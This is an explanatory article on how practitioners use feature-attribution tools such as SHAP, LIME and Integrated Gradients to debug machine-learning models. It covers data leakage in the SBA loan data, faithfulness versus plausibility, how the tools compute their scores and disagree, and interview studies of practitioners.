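# Explanation tools in model debugging: how practitioners use them, how valid they are and how far they are trusted

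## What explanation tools are and what it means to trust one

Explanation tools are software that describes why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves overall. SHAP and LIME, two of the best known, score each input by how much it contributed to a prediction. Saliency maps do the same for the pixels of an image and display the scores as a heat map. Practitioners, meaning the data scientists and engineers who build, test or maintain models, use these tools to justify decisions, learn about their data and look for faults in models. They depend on the tools most when looking for faults, because they do not yet know what is wrong and so cannot check the explanation against a known answer.

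### A loan model

To predict whether a small business will repay a loan, a bank can train a model on a table of past loans, with one loan per row. Most of the columns are features, the facts the model takes as input, such as the loan's term in months, its amount, the borrower's industry and the number of employees. One column holds the label, which records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new application, the trained model returns a prediction, usually a probability of default.

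In 2018 Min Li, Amy Mickel and Stanley Taylor released a table of this kind with *Should This Loan be Approved or Denied?*, a classroom exercise in which students act as loan officers. The records come from the U.S. Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees part of the loans that banks make to small firms. For *CatBoost model with synthetic features in application to loan risk assessment*, Wang and Cheng (2021) cut the national file of 899,164 loans to about 221,500 by removing faulty entries and keeping only the years 2003 to 2008, then trained several kinds of model on the remaining loans. Their best model classified 95.84% of loans correctly.

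### Why an accurate model can be faulty

Practitioners normally measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of rows not used in training. A high score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples. It is much weaker evidence that the model will judge the next applicant correctly, because the test rows come from the same table as the training rows and share its defects.

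The SBA loans have such a defect. In *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) examined the recorded term in an extract of 2,102 SBA loans. Of the loans whose term was a multiple of 12 months, 3.6% had defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest. Loans that ran their full course have a term in whole years, while the other terms apparently reflect the month in which a loan went wrong. The column therefore contains the outcome that the model is supposed to predict, which a bank could not know when deciding on an application. Liashkov and colleagues removed the column. Their figures cover only the extract, so they do not show how much of the 95.84% on the national file depends on the same defect. But Wang and Cheng report an average term of about 45 months for defaulted loans and 87 for repaid ones, as one would expect if the national file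 records failed loans as shorter than they were meant to be.

This is data leakage, which *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) defines as inadvertently training on information that would not be available at deployment. It cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Some leaks are easy to spot. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that accuracies in the high 90s are possible on data from the lender Lending Club if the features include the total paid back on the loan. Other leaks are spread over many columns. In the loan book of Bondora, a peer-to-peer lender, Liashkov and colleagues found 31 columns that the lender could only have filled in after making the loan. They measured each column's AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Only one column exceeded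 0.95 alone, but the other 30 together reached 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 legitimate columns.

A model can also score well for the wrong reason even when no column has leaked. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one newswire. Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, and a simple classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 penalizes both missed and falsely flagged articles, and its maximum is 1). The classifier had learned the newswire's house style. On an independent set of fact-checked claims, the AUCs of this classifier and the two other models compared fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. House style is a spurious signal, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

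### Glass-box models and post hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation tool. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one contribution per feature. Each contribution can follow a curve of any shape but depends on only one feature, so a practitioner can plot and read it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues call such models glass-box models in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), and on their census data the GAM was as accurate as a less readable model (0.907 against 0.904). On the SBA extract, a GAM's curve for loan term should show a sharp dip at every twelfth month if it is drawn in enough detail, and a practitioner who saw this would probably ask why.

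The competing model was a set of boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Nobody can understand such a model or a neural network by reading it, so practitioners use post hoc explanations, which they compute after training from the model's outputs or internal values.

The most common form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Suppose a toy model predicts the risk of default on a loan as 0.40 − 0.003 × (term in months) + 0.04 × (missed payments). The average applicant wants an 80-month loan and has missed one payment, which gives a risk of 0.20. An applicant who wants a 50-month loan and has missed three payments gets 0.37. The shorter term accounts for 0.003 × 30 = 0.09 of the difference, and the two extra missed payments account for 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter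 *Methods Overview* points out that for a linear model like this one, these numbers are the Shapley values, the quantities from game theory that SHAP computes. They depend on the comparison group. If the same model is used to compare the same applicant with people who also want 50-month loans, the contribution of the term drops to zero.

A local explanation describes a single prediction, for example by splitting one applicant's score among the features. A global explanation describes the model across a whole dataset, for example by ranking its features. Wang and Cheng ranked features by the importance scores that tree models supply. The loan term came first in both models they examined, with almost three times the score of the runner-up. LIME gives only local explanations, while the SHAP package can also combine many local scores into a global explanation. For debugging, *Methods Overview*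 recommends local methods for odd predictions, such as the one with the largest error, where the cause may be a hard case, a weak model or a wrong label. It describes global methods as more useful for improving a model in general.

### Debugging and the places where faults arise

Debugging means detecting, locating and repairing a fault in a model, its training data or its inputs. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as any contamination that makes a model produce incorrect predictions or learn associations that cause errors. The second part of this definition covers the loan example, where a model that relies on the recorded term is faulty even while its test predictions are correct.

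They sort bugs by source, following the two steps of supervised learning. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(X, Y; θ), which measures the gap between the model's outputs for the training inputs X and the labels Y. Prediction applies the trained function f to a new input x, giving f(x; θ). A bug can enter through the training data X and Y, the parameters θ, or the new input x.

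Faults in the training data include wrong labels and spurious signals. If every bird in a set of photographs appears against a blue sky, a model may learn to recognise the sky instead of the bird. Many of the problems practitioners face seem to come from the data. When Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about everyday problems, five of the six themes that emerged concerned data, including badly filled-in missing values, duplicate categories and redundant features. Faults in the parameters come from the training code or from handling of the finished model. A bug may reset some of the weights to their starting values, or freeze layers of a network that training should have adjusted. At test time, the inputs may differ in kind from anything in the training data, or reach the model in a different format. For example, a bank's live system might send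 loan amounts in thousands of dollars to a model trained on single dollars, which would make the predictions useless even if the model were sound.

The source of a fault limits which explanations could reveal it. For example, a feature ranking computed on the training data cannot reveal a units error that first occurs in the live system.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks right but misdescribes the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible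 explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

In debugging, plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. A loan officer would find an explanation plausible if it listed missed payments and heavy debts. For a model trained on the SBA extract, the faithful explanation might be that the model rates the applicant as high risk because the loan term is not divisible by 12. This looks absurd, but it is the explanation that would lead a practitioner to the fault.

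People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an artificial example, a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because they recognize highlighted punctuation as a sign of an error, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

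Jacovi and Goldberg accept explanations that are less than perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will always be possible to find inputs on which the two disagree. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They hold glass-box models to the same standard, because a claim that a model is readable still needs checking. Researchers have not settled how to measure degrees of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary from one task or model to another.

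### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the confidence a person states or feels in a model or a tool. Reliance is behaviour, which researchers measure by whether the person follows the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, and stresses that neither measure can substitute for the other. For example, someone may have to use a system they distrust. The review defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

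Suppose a loan model is right on 90 out of 100 applications. An officer who always follows it has a reliance of 100% and makes ten bad decisions. A colleague who overrules it only on its ten errors has a reliance of 90% and makes none. A study that measured only agreement with the model, or only the officers' stated trust in it, could easily rank the first officer higher.

Practitioners must decide how far to trust both the model and the tool that explains it. Trusting the tool can be a reason to trust the model less, as when the tool exposes data leakage. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Most experiments on reliance, however, have tested novices rather than practitioners, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

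### From model to decision

Using an explanation tool to make a decision involves five steps. The model computes a prediction, the tool scores the features, and a person reads the resulting picture, forms a belief and acts on it. An error can occur at any step, and getting one step right does not correct a mistake at another.

In the SBA example, the first error is in the model, which has learned from a column that contains the outcome. *Methods Overview* describes attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME as a kind of model on top of the model, and this second model may add its own error by simplifying too much. A tool that summarised the effect of the loan term as a straight line would show risk falling gently as loans get longer, when the model's predictions depend on whether the term is a multiple of 12.

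Practitioners can misread an explanation when the feature labels are wrong. For years researchers used a table of German loans from the 1970s in which, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the documentation had reversed the codes for whether the borrower was a foreign worker. Under the documented codes, fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the older file. The mistake does not change any prediction or attribution score, because the model uses only the codes. But a practitioner who sees "foreign worker" beside a bar that raises the predicted risk will conclude that the model penalises foreigners, when it is actually penalising Germans.

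Wang and Cheng appear to have gone wrong in what they believed. Their ranking, which put the loan's term first, may describe their models correctly. From it they concluded that banks should pay close attention to the term of a loan, and that longer loans default less on average. This advice about lending rests on evidence about the models, and it fails if the term column was important because of how defaults were recorded. Faithfulness is therefore only part of validity, which is whether a method's output supports the conclusion its user draws from it.

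People may not act on what they believe, even when the belief is correct. A practitioner who suspects that a column leaks the label can drop it and retrain, or release the model anyway because its accuracy is high and the deadline is close. A loan officer who doubts an explanation may still approve the loan.

The central question about explanation tools is therefore when a person's confidence in an explanation is justified by what the method can show. The answer depends on what the person is confident about. Wang and Cheng's ranking gives a reader good reason to believe that their models relied heavily on the recorded loan term, but the ranking alone gives hardly any reason to believe that longer loans are safer.

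## How attribution tools compute their scores and why they disagree

A GAM's formula already divides each prediction among the features:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_M(x_M)

Here b is a constant, M is the number of features, and each g is one feature's curve. A practitioner can see what the loan term contributes to an applicant's score by reading the height of the loan-term curve at that applicant's term. The rest of the curve shows what any other term would contribute. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

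In a neural network or a set of boosted trees, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. For example, missed payments might matter a lot for a large loan and hardly at all for a small one. An attribution tool must still give missed payments a single score, and it can reasonably calculate that score in more than one way.

### LIME

LIME approximates the complex model with a linear one that only has to hold near a single input. It needs nothing from the model except its outputs, so it works with any kind of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

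1. Describe the input in terms a person can follow. For a text, this is a list of the words present. For a photograph, it is a division into patches of similar pixels (superpixels).
2. Make many altered copies, often thousands, each with some words deleted or some patches greyed out at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
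5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the words or patches present, using at most K of them. The fit minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where f(z) is the complex model's output for a copy, g(z′) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the copy's weight.

The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

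LIME can only explain a prediction using the features chosen at the start, such as patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone is spread over the whole image, so no list of patches can explain the prediction. LIME's linear model also fits badly where the complex model is highly nonlinear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies of the input and showing it to the user.

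*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) points out that, for tables, LIME's software by default sorts each numeric column into quartiles before fitting the linear model. Users may not notice this. In the SBA loan data, a quartile of loan terms would normally contain both whole years and terms that are not whole years, so LIME with its default settings would probably miss the pattern that reveals the data leakage.

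### SHAP

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time. The expected output moves at each step, and the feature just revealed gets the credit for the movement. The size of the movement can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

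φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over every S ⊆ F∖{i}

The score of feature i is φᵢ. F is the set of all features, and S is any group of features without i, including the empty group. Bars around a set mean its number of members, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are present, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what feature i adds to that group. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both fractions are ½.

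The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as the applicant's scores of 0.09 and 0.08 did in the toy loan model.

Computing the formula directly is rarely practical because the number of groups of features doubles with each added feature. A model with 20 features has more than a million groups. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are two methods that avoid computing the formula directly.

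KernelSHAP works with any model and reuses LIME's regression. It switches groups of features on and off, fills in the missing ones from a background dataset, runs the model and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a group of s features out of M gets the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of different groups of that size. LIME's weights, which its designers chose by judgement, do not have this property. With 12 features, a group of one or eleven gets 252 times the weight of a group of six. In practice KernelSHAP samples the groups. Patel used 1,500 samples for a 12-feature model, which has 4,096 groups, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds.

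TreeSHAP works only for models made of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm moves down each tree while tracking the proportion of all groups of features that would reach each leaf. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each feature. The algorithm does not sample, so repeated runs give the same scores. However, the SHAP package has two versions of TreeSHAP, which can give different scores for the same prediction. One handles absent features using the number of training rows that went down each branch, and the other uses a background dataset.

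### Gradient methods

Neural networks allow a faster approach, because software can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. For an image classifier, the gradient at a pixel measures how quickly the score for "dog" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest saliency map is a picture of these values.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss an input's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so a score based on the gradient gives no importance to the function's only input.

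Gradient maps of images also tend to look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposes averaging the maps of several noisy copies of the image:

Ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σ G(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

G is the plain gradient map, n is the number of copies, and εₖ is random noise drawn separately for each copy from a normal distribution. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the averaged maps are slightly less precise about the exact input, but clearer and closer to what people expect. This makes them more plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are more faithful.

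Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the flat regions. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which matches the change in the output. In general, the features' scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Software approximates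 the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to this difference.

The baseline strongly affects the result. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a crow's black feathers would get a score of zero even if the network relied on them to recognise the bird.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

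SHAP also needs a stand-in for missing information. The formula uses v(S), the output when only some features are present, but most models cannot run with a column missing. Something has to fill the gap, and there are three common choices:

- **Fixed baseline.** The absent features take the values of one reference input, such as all zeros or the average applicant.
- **Marginal.** The absent features take values from randomly drawn rows of the data, whatever the values of the present features. The model's outputs are then averaged over these rows.
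- **Conditional.** The absent features take values only from cases that match the present features. If the applicant is 22 years old, the length of the credit history comes from other 22-year-olds.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the marginal and conditional averages as by far the most popular, but others exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight variants in a study with fraud analysts.

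A small example shows how much the choice matters. The model is f = x₁, so it outputs the first feature and ignores the second. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both are 1 in the input being explained, so the prediction is 1.

With neither feature present, the expected output is 0.5 under both the marginal and the conditional choice. With x₁ present, it is 1 under both. The choices differ when only x₂ is present. Under the marginal choice, x₁ comes from a random row, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Under the conditional choice, x₁ comes only from rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is always 1 in those rows, so the expected output is 1.

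| Choice | Neither present | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the conditional choice, x₁ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25. The same holds for x₂.

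The marginal scores show which columns the model uses, while the conditional scores show which columns carry information about the model's output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the first as "true to the model" and the second as "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application.

For the first aim they trained a model on loans from Lending Club, ranked each applicant's features by score and reset them one by one to the average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. That result is close to guaranteed for the linear model they used, because a feature's marginal score equals the change from resetting it. For the second aim they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained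 a sparse linear model, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. They recommend the marginal choice for most explanations, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself.

Marginal and conditional scores both have drawbacks. To find the marginal score in the duplicate example, the tool runs the model with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance and that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. Conditional scores avoid such inputs but can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from health-survey data, body mass index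 received a conditional score although they had left it out of the model. Computing conditional scores also requires knowing how the features depend on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that practitioners usually have to estimate this.

Many users probably do not know that they have made this choice. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average but approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to using the marginal average. Patel describes the marginal version as the software's default.

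The difference matters when a practitioner finds a leaked column. Suppose x₁ in the example leaks the label. The marginal scores correctly show that the model ignores x₂, so the practitioner deletes x₁ and retrains. The new model will learn to use x₂ instead and be just as faulty. The conditional scores would have drawn attention to both columns, but not shown which one the first model used.

### One applicant, four sets of scores

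Methods can disagree even when they are all exact. The toy loan model predicts a risk of 0.40 − 0.003 × (term in months) + 0.04 × (missed payments). The applicant wants a 50-month loan and has missed three payments. Gradient × input, a common variant of the plain gradient, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

| Method | Loan term | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | +0.04 |
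| Gradient × input | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| SHAP, marginal | +0.09 | +0.08 |

The methods give different results, all of which are true of the model. The plain gradient ranks missed payments first, and the other methods rank the loan term first. Integrated Gradients gives the term a negative score because a 50-month loan is less risky than one of zero months. SHAP gives it a positive score because a 50-month loan is riskier than one of 80 months, the average term.

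With more complicated models, methods can disagree even if they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it remains the smaller one as both increase from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Researchers have tried to settle such questions with theorems about which methods satisfy which requirements, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to some of the original claims for Integrated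 Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and it proposes a checklist for stating them in studies.

Chance and data preparation add to the differences. Patel trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then grouped people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands before passing them to the model, without retraining it. In one of the coarsest versions, the model received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. Across the six versions tested, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people examined. For 45 to 94% of them, the predicted class stayed the same but the KernelSHAP score for age changed by more than it normally would between repeated runs. Some of this change is legitimate, since the model received different ages. LIME's scores for age mostly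 changed no more than they did between repeated runs, but LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than KernelSHAP. Feature rankings hardly changed with either method, so they are safer to rely on than the exact scores, at least for this model.

### How often the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Of these, 24 said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They instead checked whether two explanations had the same top features (21 of 25), the same signs (19) and the same order (18), and 16 also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements.

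Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match in both. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features. One computes a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using two tabular datasets, one of news texts and one of photographs.

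One of the tabular datasets was COMPAS, which has seven features about criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, feature agreement on the top five was among the higher results, but this measure could not fall below 0.6 because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three. The measures that also took order into account were lower. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were in roughly opposite order for several defendants.

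The pattern of agreement fits the toy loan model. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed much less. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output responds to changes in a feature, while the other two measure how much the feature contributes relative to a baseline.

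On the news texts, the explanations disagreed more. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, and for most pairs of methods fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both lists. The plain gradient and gradient × input had one of the better results, sharing 61% of their top words, in any order. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features when both scored the same large patches. The gradient methods, which score single pixels, hardly agreed, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Part of the contrast must come from the measure, because putting tens of thousands of pixels in order is much harder than picking out a few patches. Krishna and colleagues also found slightly less disagreement with more lenient measures.

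*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent credit-risk study, found the same partial agreement in feature rankings over a whole dataset. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. Of the 25, 13 were academics and 12 worked in industry, and 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, which helps explain why participants saw the explanations as mostly or completely disagreeing in 68% of cases.

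In 38% of the choices, participants picked neither explanation and answered that it depends. When they did choose, they had clear favourites, picking KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7.0%. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently its paper appeared, 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

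Choosing by intuition is risky in debugging, because the faithful explanation may look absurd, as it would on the SBA loans. General reasons, such as a method's theory, do not help much either, because they do not establish which question the practitioner needs to answer. One participant made this point, saying that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare a person with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour close to the input.

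Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements by personal preference or rules of thumb, five did not know how to resolve them, and only two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model. The groups were small. Krishna and colleagues also recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so their participants probably knew more about these methods than most practitioners do.

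### What a score does not mean

An attribution score describes how a model arrived at an output, not cause and effect in the world. Sarpong and Commey note that most methods compute associations, which are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. If a bank rewrote a 50-month application as a 60-month one, a model trained on the SBA extract would probably predict a much lower risk, but that would not be evidence that the borrower had become more likely to repay.

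A score also does not predict how the model's output will change if a feature changes. In the duplicate example, x₂ has a conditional score of 0.25, but changing x₂ alone has no effect on the output. In the example where the model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the second number has a Shapley value of ½. Lowering it from 3 to 2 changes nothing, and lowering it to 0 reduces the output by 1. The score averages a feature's effect over different starting points, so the effect of any particular change need not match it.

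The simplest way to find out how a model would respond to a different value is to enter that value and run the model again. This shows only the model's response to that one change, but a real applicant who pays off a debt may change several columns at once, including the credit score and the monthly payments. No run of the model can show whether the applicant would then repay the new loan.

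## How practitioners use and read the tools

Practitioners mostly use explanation tools on their own models, before anyone outside the team sees a prediction. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 30 people at some 20 companies, universities and non-profits about how they explained individual predictions. The explanations went most often to the engineers who had built the model and rarely to the people affected by its decisions.

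### What practitioners use the tools for

Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Six of the eight relied on feature attributions, most commonly Shapley values. In separate interviews, about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools described what they wanted from them. Most struggled to debug poorly performing models and hoped to learn why a model failed on certain inputs or which features they could drop.

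Practitioners often debug with these tools by comparing an explanation with what an expert would expect. One organisation in the study helps lenders explain their credit models. Before a lender launches a model, its risk analysts read the Shapley values to confirm that the model uses the same features a human would. This check can catch a model that relies on something absurd, but the model trained on the SBA loans would pass. Its loan term column leaked the outcome, but a high score for that column would look reassuring because a human loan officer would also consider the term.

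When an explanation conflicts with what people expect, it is also hard to tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the correct answer for an explanation. The organisation that works with lenders found that LIME's results did not match human intuition. LIME's instability may justify distrusting it, but a team that keeps whichever tool agrees with its experts will also tend to discard accurate explanations of strange model behaviour.

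Engineers at another organisation did find a fault by this kind of comparison. Their model was meant to detect raised cheeks in video of drivers' faces, but heat maps showed that it relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check one video at a time this way, but not 100 million frames, because averaging the heat maps produced a meaningless picture.

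For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. To understand a model, the practitioners examined individual cases, ranked the features and compared the model with earlier versions. Many had tried LIME and SHAP on cases where a model behaved unexpectedly, but they were generally uneasy about the results. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its output changed with the random seed. The same person found SHAP consistent but was not sure that this was good enough, which is a reasonable doubt because a tool can be consistently misleading.

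Feature rankings were more popular. One consultant said that the strongest features were usually banal and that the interesting ones began around fifth or sixth place. Practitioners also showed the rankings to colleagues. Hong and colleagues divide the people involved with a model into builders, "breakers" (domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for problems in it) and consumers, who use its output. Builders needed explanations to find faults and to win the trust of the other two groups. At banks, for instance, sales staff wanted to know why the model had refused a customer and what would get the customer approved.

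These two purposes can conflict, because someone searching for a fault should examine the strangest explanation most closely, while someone presenting a model to colleagues has a reason to choose the most sensible one.

More recent work shows a similar mixture of aims. For *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, 34 researchers and practitioners described a recent project. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned regulation. Understanding patterns in data is the most ambitious of these aims. One developer, interviewed by Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), was on a team that built models of product faults mainly to learn which factors caused them. Wang and Cheng took the same step when they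 went from a feature ranking to advice about lending.

Studies that recruit people for their experience with explanation tools are a poor guide to how common the tools are. Nguyen and colleagues recruited ten people who worked with machine learning in high-risk fields such as healthcare, whether or not they used explanations. Seven made little or no use of them. The other three, all among the study's six developers, used them regularly for model development, two of them through the ready-made SHAP package. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, who described how they recommend articles. Seven of the organisations personalised their service in some way, but even they rarely made explainability a priority, because daily operations came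 first.

### What users know about their tools

Many people use attribution tools without knowing how they work. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 regular users of tools such as LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were doctors who also did research on diagnostic models, and twelve were policy researchers studying models for decisions such as loan approvals. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME. None understood the details of any other method, so they would not have known what SHAP substitutes for a missing feature or how this choice affects the scores.

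To read an explanation, all 26 looked at the five to eight features with the largest scores for a prediction, and 21 also checked whether certain features raised or lowered it. Nineteen compared features by sign, rank and size. This is a sensible way to read a bar chart, but it can miss a fault spread over many small scores, like the leak in the Bondora loan book, where 30 columns together revealed the outcome.

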